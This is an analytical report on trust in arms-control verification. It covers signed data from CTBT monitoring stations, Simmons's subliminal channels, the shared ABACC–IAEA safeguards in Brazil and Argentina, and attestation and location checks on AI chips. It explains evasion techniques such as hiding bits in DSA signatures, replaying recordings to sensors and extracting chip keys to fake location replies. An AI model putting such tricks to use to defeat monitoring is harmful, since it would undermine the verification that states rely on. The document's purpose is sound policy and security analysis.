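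Sandia's researchers saw early on that signatures only move the question of trust to the keys. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Craft proposed a scheme that borrowed ways of distributing trust from commercial systems. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos recommended spreading trust in key management among several parties. In *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats*, Craft doubted that there was a consensus on security requirements and noted that nobody had clearly stated which threats the system should address.

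### Why a shared secret would not do

The older way to authenticate a message uses a single secret key that the sender and the receiver both hold. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. Because both use the same key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one.

This may be tolerable for one inspector with one sensor, because the inspector has no reason to deceive itself, but it fails when the evidence has to convince somebody else. If all 187 signatories held the key for the Chiang Mai station, any of them could forge a Thai reading, and Thailand could dismiss a genuine reading as a forgery.

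Separate keys wouldn't solve this. Giving each station a different key for each signatory would require 321 × 187, or about 60,000 keys, and each frame would have to carry 187 codes. Even then, each state could forge the codes made with its own keys, so it couldn't use them to prove anything to another state.

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommends using public-key signatures in multilateral regimes like this one and signing data at every critical station. Every state can then check the signature on a reading, which only the station's token can produce.

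### Simmons and the host who reads everything

Before the treaty existed, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked for years on seismic sensors that one superpower might place on the other's territory. The verifier wanted to be sure the host hadn't altered the readings, and the host wanted to read every message before it left the country to be sure it contained only seismic data. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls this "authentication without secrecy".

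With a single shared key, the sensor encrypts its message and the host receives the key only after passing the message on, because a host that had the key beforehand could forge messages. If the message contained something forbidden, the host finds out too late. With a key pair, the host can safely hold the checking key from the start, so it can read each message before passing it on.

The host might also try to disown a genuine message. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the example of a state claiming that the official in charge of its key had defected and forged the signature. Sandia responded by having the sensor package generate its keys internally after both sides had sealed it, so no official ever had them. The builders put the package in a steel tube in a drill hole, then filled the hole with concrete. The seismometer would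 record the shaking from any attempt to dig it out. To guard against hidden functions, designers proposed that one side make several devices and the other take some apart, much as MacArthur and colleagues later suggested for warhead detectors.

Simmons went further in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), proposing to chain two or more authentication channels together, with each party contributing one and having to trust only its own. A simple version would put three signing units in the package, one each from the host, the verifier and an outside arbiter, and would accept a reading only if it carried all three signatures. If the host leaked its own key to cast doubt on the record, the verifier still couldn't forge the arbiter's signature, so the arbiter would have no reason to doubt the reading.

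Simmons's scheme divides the signature itself among the parties. No group smaller than all of them together can make a forgery that escapes detection, and nobody has to keep any of the data secret from anyone else. As far as the Sandia slides show, the CTBT stations use a simpler scheme in which a single token signs for each station.

### The subliminal channel

In 1983 Simmons showed that a host could read every message, check every signature and still miss a hidden message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons 1998) traces the discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles. According to Anderson, the plan was to shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, sign that one bit and send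 it to Moscow through an American facility.

The Americans could accept this only if the reports carried no other information. Ten extra bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so if that many could be hidden in each sensor's report, Moscow would know which silos to target.

The trick requires more than one valid signature for the same message. In the smallest version, the sensor secretly has two signing keys, and signatures from both pass the host's check. The host checks the message, finds that its contents are as expected, and forwards it. The receiver knows both keys and works out which one the sensor used, reading the first as 0 and the second as 1.

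Common signature schemes leave much more room. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the signer picks a new random number *k* for each message and computes the first part of the signature as

*r* = (*g*ᵏ mod *p*) mod *q*,

where *g*, *p* and *q* are public numbers. A rigged sensor can try one *k* after another until ten agreed binary digits of *r* happen to spell out the number of the silo. This takes about a thousand attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer, and the signature it ends up with is perfectly valid.

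Simmons found a larger channel in a related scheme by ElGamal. There the signature has two parts, *x* and *y*, which satisfy

*m* = *ux* + *ky* (mod *p* − 1),

where *m* is the message and *u* is the private key. Someone who knows *u* can usually solve this for *k*, so the sensor can use *k* itself to carry a hidden message as long as the open one. The price is that a verifier who knows *u* can also forge signatures. Making the key inside the sealed package should therefore close this larger channel, although a rigged sensor could leak the key through the smaller one, ten digits at a time.

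Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme with no random choice, such as RSA, so that each message has only one possible signature. Somewhat surprisingly, CTBT stations use ECDSA, a relative of DSA that also picks a random number for each signature. Less is at stake than with the silos, though, because a seismic station isn't beside a missile and members are entitled to see nearly everything its sensors record. Besides, a rigged digitiser could probably hide more information in the last digits of its noisy readings than in the signatures.

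### Before the signature

A signature doesn't show how the numbers reached the token. The host's technicians can enter the vault, where they could replace the seismometer with a device that plays back a recording of a quiet night. The token would sign the recording with today's date. Simmons's 1988 solution does not cover this, because it assumes that the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data after the sensor has produced them.

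The intrusion switch should reveal the visit, but technicians also visit for legitimate reasons. In 2025 more than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support, some of it remote. A host could do the rewiring during a repair that Vienna knew about, or bypass the switch.

Sandia's designers combine signatures with geophysical checks in a "two-factor approach". Analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes, because every site has its own pattern of wind, surf and traffic, which a substitute signal may not match. They also compare the station's signals with those of the rest of the system, a check that is even harder to fool. A large earthquake shows up across much of the network, so if one station records nothing while its neighbours record shaking, something is wrong with it.

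A careful host would play the recording for only a few minutes, around the time of its own test, and hope no earthquake arrived. This might well go unnoticed at the station, but it wouldn't hide the test, because the waves would also reach stations in other countries. Coxhead and Jepsen expect most events of interest to register at several stations, usually in different countries. The system detected North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009, although North Korea hadn't signed the treaty and ran none of the stations.

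The same comparison protects a state from a false accusation. If a host faked the signal of an explosion across the border, no other station would have recorded a matching signal, and the data centre in Vienna identifies events by matching signals across stations.

The comparison works less well for small explosions. Their weaker waves reach fewer stations and are harder to tell apart from the roughly 100 events the system was reporting each day when Coxhead and Jepsen wrote. For the smallest tests, the only stations with a clear signal may be those nearest the test site, and the host may run them all. A host would gain most from tampering in these cases. States can fill some of the gap with satellite images and data from the many seismic stations outside the treaty system.

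Radionuclide stations offer fewer comparisons, because a plume of radioactive gas may drift over only one of them, days or weeks after the explosion. But they collect physical samples, which one of the treaty's certified laboratories can measure again. Most hosts have no such laboratory, so the second measurement will often take place abroad. It still depends on the sample being genuine, and where staff collect samples by hand, the host's employees could substitute a clean one.

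Staff at the Vienna centre can also make mistakes or act dishonestly. The centre's software screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and busy governments may never look at those events. Draelos saw the centre as a possible single point of failure and recommended that no one person be able to produce a bulletin alone. National centres could also keep backup copies of the data and, as long as the signatures could still be trusted, write their own bulletins. The protocol helps by giving every member equal access to the data, and a state can ask the centre to apply that state's screening rules instead of the standard ones.

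Each state decides how much of the analysis to do itself. Some national centres analyse the raw data, while others only read the bulletins. The CTBTO provides free software and training to narrow the gap, but a government without seismologists still has to trust someone else's analysis.

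## Two verifiers for the same facilities: Brazil, Argentina and the IAEA

Under the CTBT, each member state decides for itself what the evidence shows. In Brazil and Argentina, the IAEA and an agency belonging to the two countries inspect the same nuclear facilities, and each agency must reach its own verdict.

In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina were both developing uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 and can produce reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, bomb material. Both had recently been under military rule, and neither had joined the NPT.

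The two governments first exchanged visits. A Brazilian delegation toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines toured Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar a year later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. In November 1990 the governments declared a common system for accounting for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections and opened negotiations with the IAEA, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*.

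In July 1991, Brazil and Argentina agreed to set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, to run the common system. On 13 December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which entered into force in March 1994. Marzo (2025), one of ABACC's two senior officers, writes that Euratom in Europe is the only other regional system of this sort.

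### Neighbours as inspectors

Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of the year they work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Their governments nominate them, and a four-member Commission, two from each country, appoints them. The permanent technical staff consists of six Argentines and six Brazilians, and the two most senior swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

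ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) presents drawing inspectors from industry as an advantage, because they know how such plants work. This practice also means that each inspector's regular employer has an interest in good relations with the neighbouring country.

In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. This took 543 inspector-days, 387 of them in Brazil. ABACC called up 55 of the 100 inspectors on its list. For 2025 it reports 119 inspections, 75 facilities and 98 inspectors.

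The annual report contains no budget. NTI puts ABACC's spending at around $20 million for its first 1,200 or so inspections, or about $17,000 each. This average is a rough guide at best, since ABACC had done more than 3,000 inspections by 2018. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, each party pays for its own work, and the IAEA pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request.

### What the IAEA may borrow and what it must do itself

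The agreement's text, IAEA's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), also known as INFCIRC/435, contains two principles that pull against each other. ABACC and the IAEA must each reach independent conclusions, and they must avoid unnecessary duplication. The more work they share, the less independent their conclusions are. The agreement settles this task by task:

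| Task | ABACC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects the two states' reports, keeps central accounts and sends monthly changes to the IAEA | Builds its own inventory from ABACC's reports and corrects it with its own findings |
| Plant design | Gathers the information, using the IAEA's questionnaire, and examines it | Examines the same information separately and can check it on site |
| Inspections | Carries out its own and sends the IAEA the reports | Carries out its own, taking ABACC's into account |
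| Samples | Takes them from randomly selected items | Takes them from the same items at the same time |
| Verdict | Reports to the two governments | Reports to its Board of Governors |

The IAEA bases its verdict on material unaccounted for, the amount the books show minus the amount a physical count finds. If a plant's books show 10,000 kg of uranium and the count finds 9,990 kg, the figure is 10 kg. The IAEA has to state this figure for each accounting area along with its margin of error, because a 10 kg difference means little if the measurements could be off by 15 kg.

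To check the figure, the IAEA may take its own measurements of any of the nuclear material, test the calibration of instruments, watch staff take samples, and get duplicates of those samples. It may bring its own equipment, but it needs agreement, written into the detailed arrangements for the plant, to install that equipment or apply its own seals.

ABACC's work can reduce the number of IAEA inspections. In setting that number, the IAEA considers how independent ABACC is of the plant operators, how promptly its reports arrive and whether they agree with the IAEA's own findings. So the IAEA has to keep doing enough of its own measuring to judge whether ABACC's work justifies fewer inspections. If the IAEA decides that ABACC no longer meets the conditions, a Liaison Committee of all four parties has to meet as soon as possible. The committee also meets every year, most recently in Rio de Janeiro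 on 3 November 2026.

### Two agencies, one camera

The two agencies call their sharing of equipment "joint use". In 2024 the two countries' plants had 80 surveillance cameras, of which ABACC owned 47 and the IAEA presumably owned the other 33. ABACC also applied 1,265 seals that year. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a door since the last visit.

If ABACC supplies a camera that watches a pool of spent fuel, the IAEA has to worry about a device from an agency run by the two states under inspection. It can address this concern at several points in the camera's life.

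1. **Before installation**, both agencies examine the camera. ABACC lists a first joint remote "certification" of a shared camera among the milestones of its recent history. The word here means what warhead specialists call authentication.
2. **While it runs**, the camera can protect its own pictures. The two agencies have been replacing older models with the Next Generation Surveillance System, whose cameras sign images inside a tamper-indicating housing.
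3. **Between visits**, equipment at three Argentine nuclear power plants and at Brazil's Angra 2 reports remotely on whether it is working. The agencies can then repair a fault before it leaves a long gap in the record.
4. **During repairs**, somebody has to open the housing. ABACC made 17 technical visits in 2024 to install or maintain equipment. If its technicians work alone on a shared camera, they become the last people to have it in private, and the IAEA has to examine it again or rely on them.

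As at the seismic stations, the signature can't show what was in front of the sensor. Anyone who hangs a photograph of a full pool in front of the lens will fool both agencies, whichever one owns the camera.

ABACC and the IAEA share more than hardware. Both audit plant records with software that ABACC wrote. ABACC reports that the agencies have also trained inspectors together on Brazil's enrichment plants, with six people from each learning joint procedures for operating the equipment there. A mistake in the software or the procedures could mislead both teams.

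ABACC and the IAEA don't always adopt methods at the same time. ABACC developed a way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by trapping it on alumina pellets. Laboratories in five countries and at the IAEA validated the method. ABACC first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, while its staff were still discussing with the IAEA what it would need to approve the method for routine IAEA use.

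### How separate the evidence is

The accounts are the least independent evidence because both agencies start from the operator's numbers, which pass through the national authority to ABACC and then to the IAEA. ABACC's 95 audits in 2024 could catch inconsistencies in the records, but only physical measurement can detect false records that are consistent with each other.

For samples, the agreement has both agencies draw from the same randomly selected items, which has a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose a store holds 100 cylinders and the operator has falsified five. A random draw of ten misses all five with a probability of

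(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96),

or about 58 per cent. If both agencies sample the same ten cylinders, the chance that both miss the fraud is still 58 per cent. If each drew its own ten, it would be about 34 per cent.

There is a good reason to accept the higher figure. If two laboratories analyse material from the same cylinder and get different answers, at least one of them is wrong or lying, whereas a difference between samples from different cylinders might only reflect the contents. Joint sampling is therefore better at catching a cheating laboratory, though worse at catching a cheating operator. This matters here because ABACC's network of laboratories is in Argentina and Brazil. Those laboratories also take part in comparison exercises organised by the IAEA.

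ABACC took 49 samples of nuclear material in 2024 but made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, which can cover many more items without opening them. The IAEA has the right to take such measurements with its own instruments, and this is the easiest way for it to recover the independence it gives up by sampling jointly.

Spent fuel is difficult to measure again once it is sealed in heavy storage casks. From April to September 2024, Angra 2 moved spent fuel from the reactor site's cooling pools to dry storage, and ABACC inspectors were there almost continuously. An IAEA inspector who missed a transfer would have to rely on ABACC's observations, seals and the unattended instruments that the agencies used for part of the campaign.

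The two verifiers are most clearly separate in their inspectors. IAEA inspectors work for an international organisation, and no Argentine or Brazilian employer decides their promotion. The two states can object to individual inspectors, but the IAEA's Board could take up the matter if repeated objections impeded inspections.

### What two neighbours cannot give each other

Brazil and Argentina are rivals with good reason to watch each other closely, and Argentina would be among the first to suffer from a Brazilian bomb. But they could also agree to ignore violations at each other's plants. ABACC offers little protection against this, because the two governments nominate its inspectors, fill its Commission and pay for its work. Such an agreement is also a little less remote than it would be between real enemies, because the two governments have often taken the same side in disputes over nuclear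 inspection.

The IAEA is useful here because its inspectors and Board answer to many other states. If the IAEA can't verify that material has stayed out of weapons, the Board can report the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA also gives third countries, such as Chile or the United States, a reason to believe the result without trusting either Brazil or Argentina.

Legally, however, the IAEA's layer depends on the neighbours' layer. The Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as both states remain parties to their bilateral agreement, so they could end the first by ending the second. Both have since joined the NPT, which separately obliges them to accept IAEA inspection, so they would have to negotiate a replacement. The gap before it took effect could matter.

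### The panels at Resende

The sharpest dispute over access involved Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004, before the plant opened, Brazil covered its centrifuges with panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, saying that the design was a valuable industrial secret. Centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier and lighter isotopes partly separate.

It could cite the agreement in support, since the IAEA has to respect technological secrets, sensitive design information can stay on the host's premises, and the parties can draw a special accounting boundary around a secret step in the process. The IAEA could cite the same provisions, because each also requires that the agency remain able to do its job.

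Inspectors can check whether uranium is missing from an enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuges, by weighing and sampling what goes in and what comes out. For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 111 kg of fuel enriched to 4 per cent, that fuel contains 4.4 kg of uranium-235, and the remaining 889 kg should contain 2.7 kg. If the measured amounts don't add up, some material is missing.

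But this doesn't catch an operator who secretly feeds in extra uranium and takes out everything made from it, because the declared uranium still adds up. To rule that out, inspectors need to look for undeclared pipes or for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. The compromise reached in late 2004 let them see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. Wiping surfaces for uranium particles can reveal such traces, and ABACC collected 56 of these environmental samples in the two countries in 2024. Unannounced inspections give an operator less time to clean up or reconnect a pipe, and ABACC made 17 of them that year, 15 in Brazil.

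I think the compromise protects Brazil's design with a fairly small loss of confidence, provided that inspectors can follow every pipe up to the panels. But where the panels block both agencies' inspectors, neither agency can see what is behind them, and a third agency couldn't either.

### Whether ABACC can replace an Additional Protocol

Even thorough inspections of declared plants don't reveal secret ones. After inspectors found a hidden weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. Brazil and Argentina have declined to sign one.

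Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA's routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult the state and ABACC and get their agreement. If they refuse, the matter can go to the Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand urgent action. A host could use the time this takes to empty a building.

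The dispute peaked in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' rules on nuclear exports, tightened its conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. It required an Additional Protocol or, "pending" one, a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. NTI describes this as recognition of the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol, but the word "pending" suggests that the group accepted the regional arrangement only as a stopgap.

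Supporters of the Brazilian and Argentine position can point out that the two countries already accept two sets of inspectors, one of them from a neighbour with strong reason to be suspicious. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) calls ABACC's inspection model "strict". Brazil has also objected to taking on further obligations while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons. This fairness argument has some merit, but it is irrelevant to whether ABACC can find a hidden plant.

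The critics have the better case on that narrower question. A second inspector makes it harder to divert material from a declared plant, but adds little if the host has built an undeclared one elsewhere. ABACC's inspectors might hear rumours of such a plant through their industry contacts, but a rumour doesn't give them the right to visit a site at short notice.

DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 states that year. The IAEA draws this conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol in force. For Brazil and Argentina, it can vouch only for the material they have declared.

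### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil wants a nuclear-powered submarine, and the Quadripartite Agreement allows a state to take nuclear material out of normal inspection to fuel one. Under Article 13, the state must promise not to use the material for weapons while the special procedures apply, and must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. Normal inspection resumes once the material returns to other nuclear work. The arrangement must not involve the IAEA in approving the submarine or learning anything classified about it.

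In 2009 Brazil told both agencies that it planned a prototype reactor by 2014 and a working submarine by 2021. It opened formal talks with the IAEA on the special procedures in 2022, when no state had yet used such a clause. The talks were continuing in June 2024, when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, discussed the plans with the head of the Brazilian navy. World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development* quotes him promising the "highest non-proliferation standards". Nuclear Engineering International reported that he expected ABACC's importance to grow as the project advanced.

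Brazil argues that it negotiated this right openly in 1991 and is using the procedure that all four parties signed. Critics worry about the precedent, since a state that wanted a bomb could withdraw enriched uranium for a submarine and keep inspectors away for years by citing military secrecy.

Accounting for the fuel is hard even if the navy is honest. Inspectors could measure it before it goes into the reactor and again after it comes out, but some of the uranium-235 will have been used up. To work out how much should be left, they would need to know how hard the reactor ran, which could reveal submarine movements that the navy has good reason to keep secret. An information barrier might help if both sides could trust it.

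ABACC's role is also unsettled. Brazil has to notify the IAEA through ABACC, but Article 13 provides for an arrangement between the IAEA and the state alone. Argentina's inspectors, who give the system much of its value at ordinary plants, have no defined part in that arrangement.

The submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). The delay leaves time to negotiate, but Article 13 also covers prototypes, and the reactor on land will need fuel well before the submarine does.

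## The chip as a layer held by its maker

The IAEA can bring its own camera to an enrichment plant in Brazil, but a verifier checking a data centre can't bring its own AI chips, because the host's chips are what it has come to check. If those chips report on their own work, the report is only as trustworthy as the people who designed and made them. Baker and colleagues think this layer has the most severe security problems of their six.

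### From power-on to signed report

A chip that reports on itself combines secure boot, which admits only approved system software, with remote attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. On a typical chip they work together like this:

1. In the factory, the maker stores its public key in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite later. The chip also gets a private key of its own, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
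2. When the power comes on, a small fixed program checks the maker's signature on the first piece of system software and stops if the signature is wrong. That piece checks the next one in the same way, and so on.
3. The chip computes a hash of each piece as it loads.
4. A verifier who wants a report sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the hashes together with the number, so the host can't answer with last month's report.
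5. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to check that the signature came from a real chip, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

The verifier now knows which system software is running, but not what work the chip has done. To show the work, Baker and colleagues propose that the approved software sign a record, called a workload certificate, that a certain model came from certain code and data, or that a certain text came from a certain model. Developers have built and published a limited version.

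The easiest way for the host to evade verification is to produce no certificate for the forbidden work. If secure boot is optional, the host could switch it off for a month and train whatever it wanted. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure boot to be permanent, or at least impossible to disable without leaving a trace. If it can be disabled, inspectors have to examine randomly chosen chips for traces.

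Many newer chips support Confidential Computing. The host and the verifier each send encrypted data that only one agreed program, on one particular chip, can open. Both read the program beforehand, and a signature confirms that the result came from it. The UK AI Security Institute has used this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The chip does the same job as the information barrier on a warhead detector, and in both cases the parties need a reason to trust the result they are shown.

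### Who could forge the report

Several parties have a hand in the signed report, and each could falsify it in its own way.

| Position | Usual holder | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chip company, such as Nvidia | Add a hidden function that makes the chip report approved software while it runs something else |
| Foundry, which turns the design into silicon | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | Add or change circuits without telling the designer |
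| Holder of the key that approves system software | Chip company | Approve a version that signs false records |
| Issuer of the chips' certificates | Chip company | Certify a key that belongs to no chip, then use it to sign invented reports |
| Owner of the building | Host | Attack the chip physically or extract its private key |

One company fills three of the five positions, and it is subject to the laws of one state. If a Chinese data centre uses American chips, an American verifier might accept the chips' signatures, but the Chinese host would have to wonder what else the chips do. Huawei has also built or announced a version of Confidential Computing. If the data centre used Huawei chips, the American verifier would be the one with reason for doubt, because it would be checking the host's declaration against a certificate from China's own national champion.

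### Why the maker's position is hard to share

Baker and colleagues doubt that more inspection alone would solve the problem. A rival's supply chain offers many places to interfere, and the chip then spends years in the host's building. Cameras can guard against physical attacks on it there, but not against attacks through software.

Mistakes are also hard to repair. The maker can fix some flaws by updating the chip's system software, but not flaws in the circuits. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Replacing only those would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Software updates create a different problem, because whoever has the authority to send them out could also use it to change what the chip reports.

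Chip companies have commercial reasons not to put security first. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade them to give up performance for it. The experts interviewed often recommended a separate region of the chip used only for security, because a small, simple part is easier to protect. Nvidia's AI chips instead handle security on a processor that also does other work.

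Chip security has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. But breaking the secure boot on iPhones, which was common in the early 2010s, has become much harder. Baker and colleagues say today's features may be secure enough, but expect AI chips will probably have design flaws that a state could exploit and nobody could repair unless there is a major effort to prevent this.

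### Checking the manufacture

An obvious remedy is to take finished chips apart, as MacArthur and colleagues proposed for warhead detectors. Sampling would be cheap. If someone had altered 1 per cent of a very large batch, the chance that a random sample of 300 chips included at least one altered chip would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million.

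Recognising an altered chip is harder, because a modern chip is so complex. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, call comprehensive inspection of a finished chip infeasible and note that attackers at the foundry can evade the tests that designers run afterwards. They recommend making the design harder to tamper with before it leaves the designer, and built a tool that counts the ways a given attack could fit into a given layout. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files among the unsolved problems.

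Another approach is to limit what the foundry knows about the design. *ASSURE* (2020) describes split manufacturing, in which different foundries each make part of a chip, and locking, in which the chip doesn't work properly until the designer installs a secret key after manufacture. Engineers developed both mainly to stop foundries from stealing designs, but a foundry that doesn't know what a circuit does will also find it harder to sabotage precisely. Locking doesn't protect a verifier from a designer it distrusts, because the designer has the key.

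Companies could also sign records at every stage. At an event that the industry association SEMI described in May 2026, a speaker from AMD proposed cryptographic links between the design files, the factory data and the finished silicon, with independent validation. Without that validation, the records would only prove that the maker's account had stayed the same.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey attacks from design through manufacture and the countermeasures against them. They find that no single technique is sufficient, so they argue for combining several and reserving the most thorough checks for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do most damage. They propose that neutral third-party authorities do the verifying, using data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets, because chipmakers tell outsiders very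 little about their factories. This wouldn't guarantee that a chip is clean, but it would give both states a shared measure of how thoroughly it has been checked. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research group Flashbots, is more hopeful and describes a verifiable supply chain as within reach.

### The H20 and the location checks

No treaty relies on any of this yet, but China has already asked Nvidia to prove that its H20 chip contains nothing extra. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The US government banned sales of the chip in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. On 31 July China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor.

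Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement. The statement cites US lawmakers' calls for tracking and location features in exported chips, and American AI experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, had made a similar point about tracking to Reuters that year, saying he believed much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's products. American lawmakers made such claims to show that a tracking law was practical, but the Chinese regulator could use them as grounds for suspicion.

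Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the allegation in a reply that Dataconomy (2025) reported, writing "No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that a hidden control is a vulnerability that anyone might find, and called hard-coded controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it doesn't show that Nvidia hasn't built one, and a company that had would issue the same denial. Chinese laboratories were free to take apart as many H20s as they could buy, but they still couldn't have proved that the chip had no backdoor.

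Security may not have been the only motive. Chinese state media complained that the H20 was not safe, advanced or environmentally friendly. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the authorities urged companies to buy Chinese chips during a security review. An outsider can't easily tell a host's honest worry about a foreign chip from a wish to protect its own industry.

Despite the suspicion, China let three of its largest technology firms buy the more powerful H200 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia confirmed an order that spring. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified that no H200s had yet gone to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).

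The American proposal has also changed. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and an August 2025 text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The newer wording requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, and on-site audits can satisfy it.

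Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date could bring the chips back for the day. On 18 November, Rehman wrote that Congress was still negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill and that the final text was due in December.

The strictest way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal, or ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The host can add delay, which makes the chip look more distant, but it can't make the signal travel faster. It could also extract the chip's private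 key and give it to an ordinary computer near the server, which would answer for a chip in another country. The location check therefore depends on the same key as the chip's other reports.

Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in March 2026 called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. It already offers customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that can indicate which country their chips are in. The tool helps honest customers track their own chips, but smugglers presumably wouldn't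 use it.

### Taking the chip out of one company's hands

Instead of asking the two states to trust the maker, an agreement could share out its positions. One way is for both states to vet an open design. They couldn't read through 80 billion transistors together, but they might manage a small security part. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs for a part that would meter a chip's computing:

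- Thousands of tiny identical blocks spread across the chip. At under 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of an H100. Losing a few wouldn't matter much, but no single casing could protect them all.
- One extra "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure that watches everything entering and leaving the chip. Its proponents recommend basing it on open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. One part is easier to protect, but its failure would disable the whole layer, and nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
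- The performance counters that the H100 already has. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that guarantee-processor mechanisms serve as a "trusted third party" between states. Ansari thinks such a part only needs to show tampering reliably, as the IAEA's seals do, and need not be impossible to break. Even so, one estimate he cites is that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide enough use another four years.

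An open design also doesn't show what the factory produced, so both states would want observers there. This is more practical than it sounds because the industry is unusually concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. They propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, which would also make it harder to swap a chip along the way. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so agreeing on the observers could be harder than agreeing on the design. Ansari also warns that the industry may become less concentrated before the research is finished.

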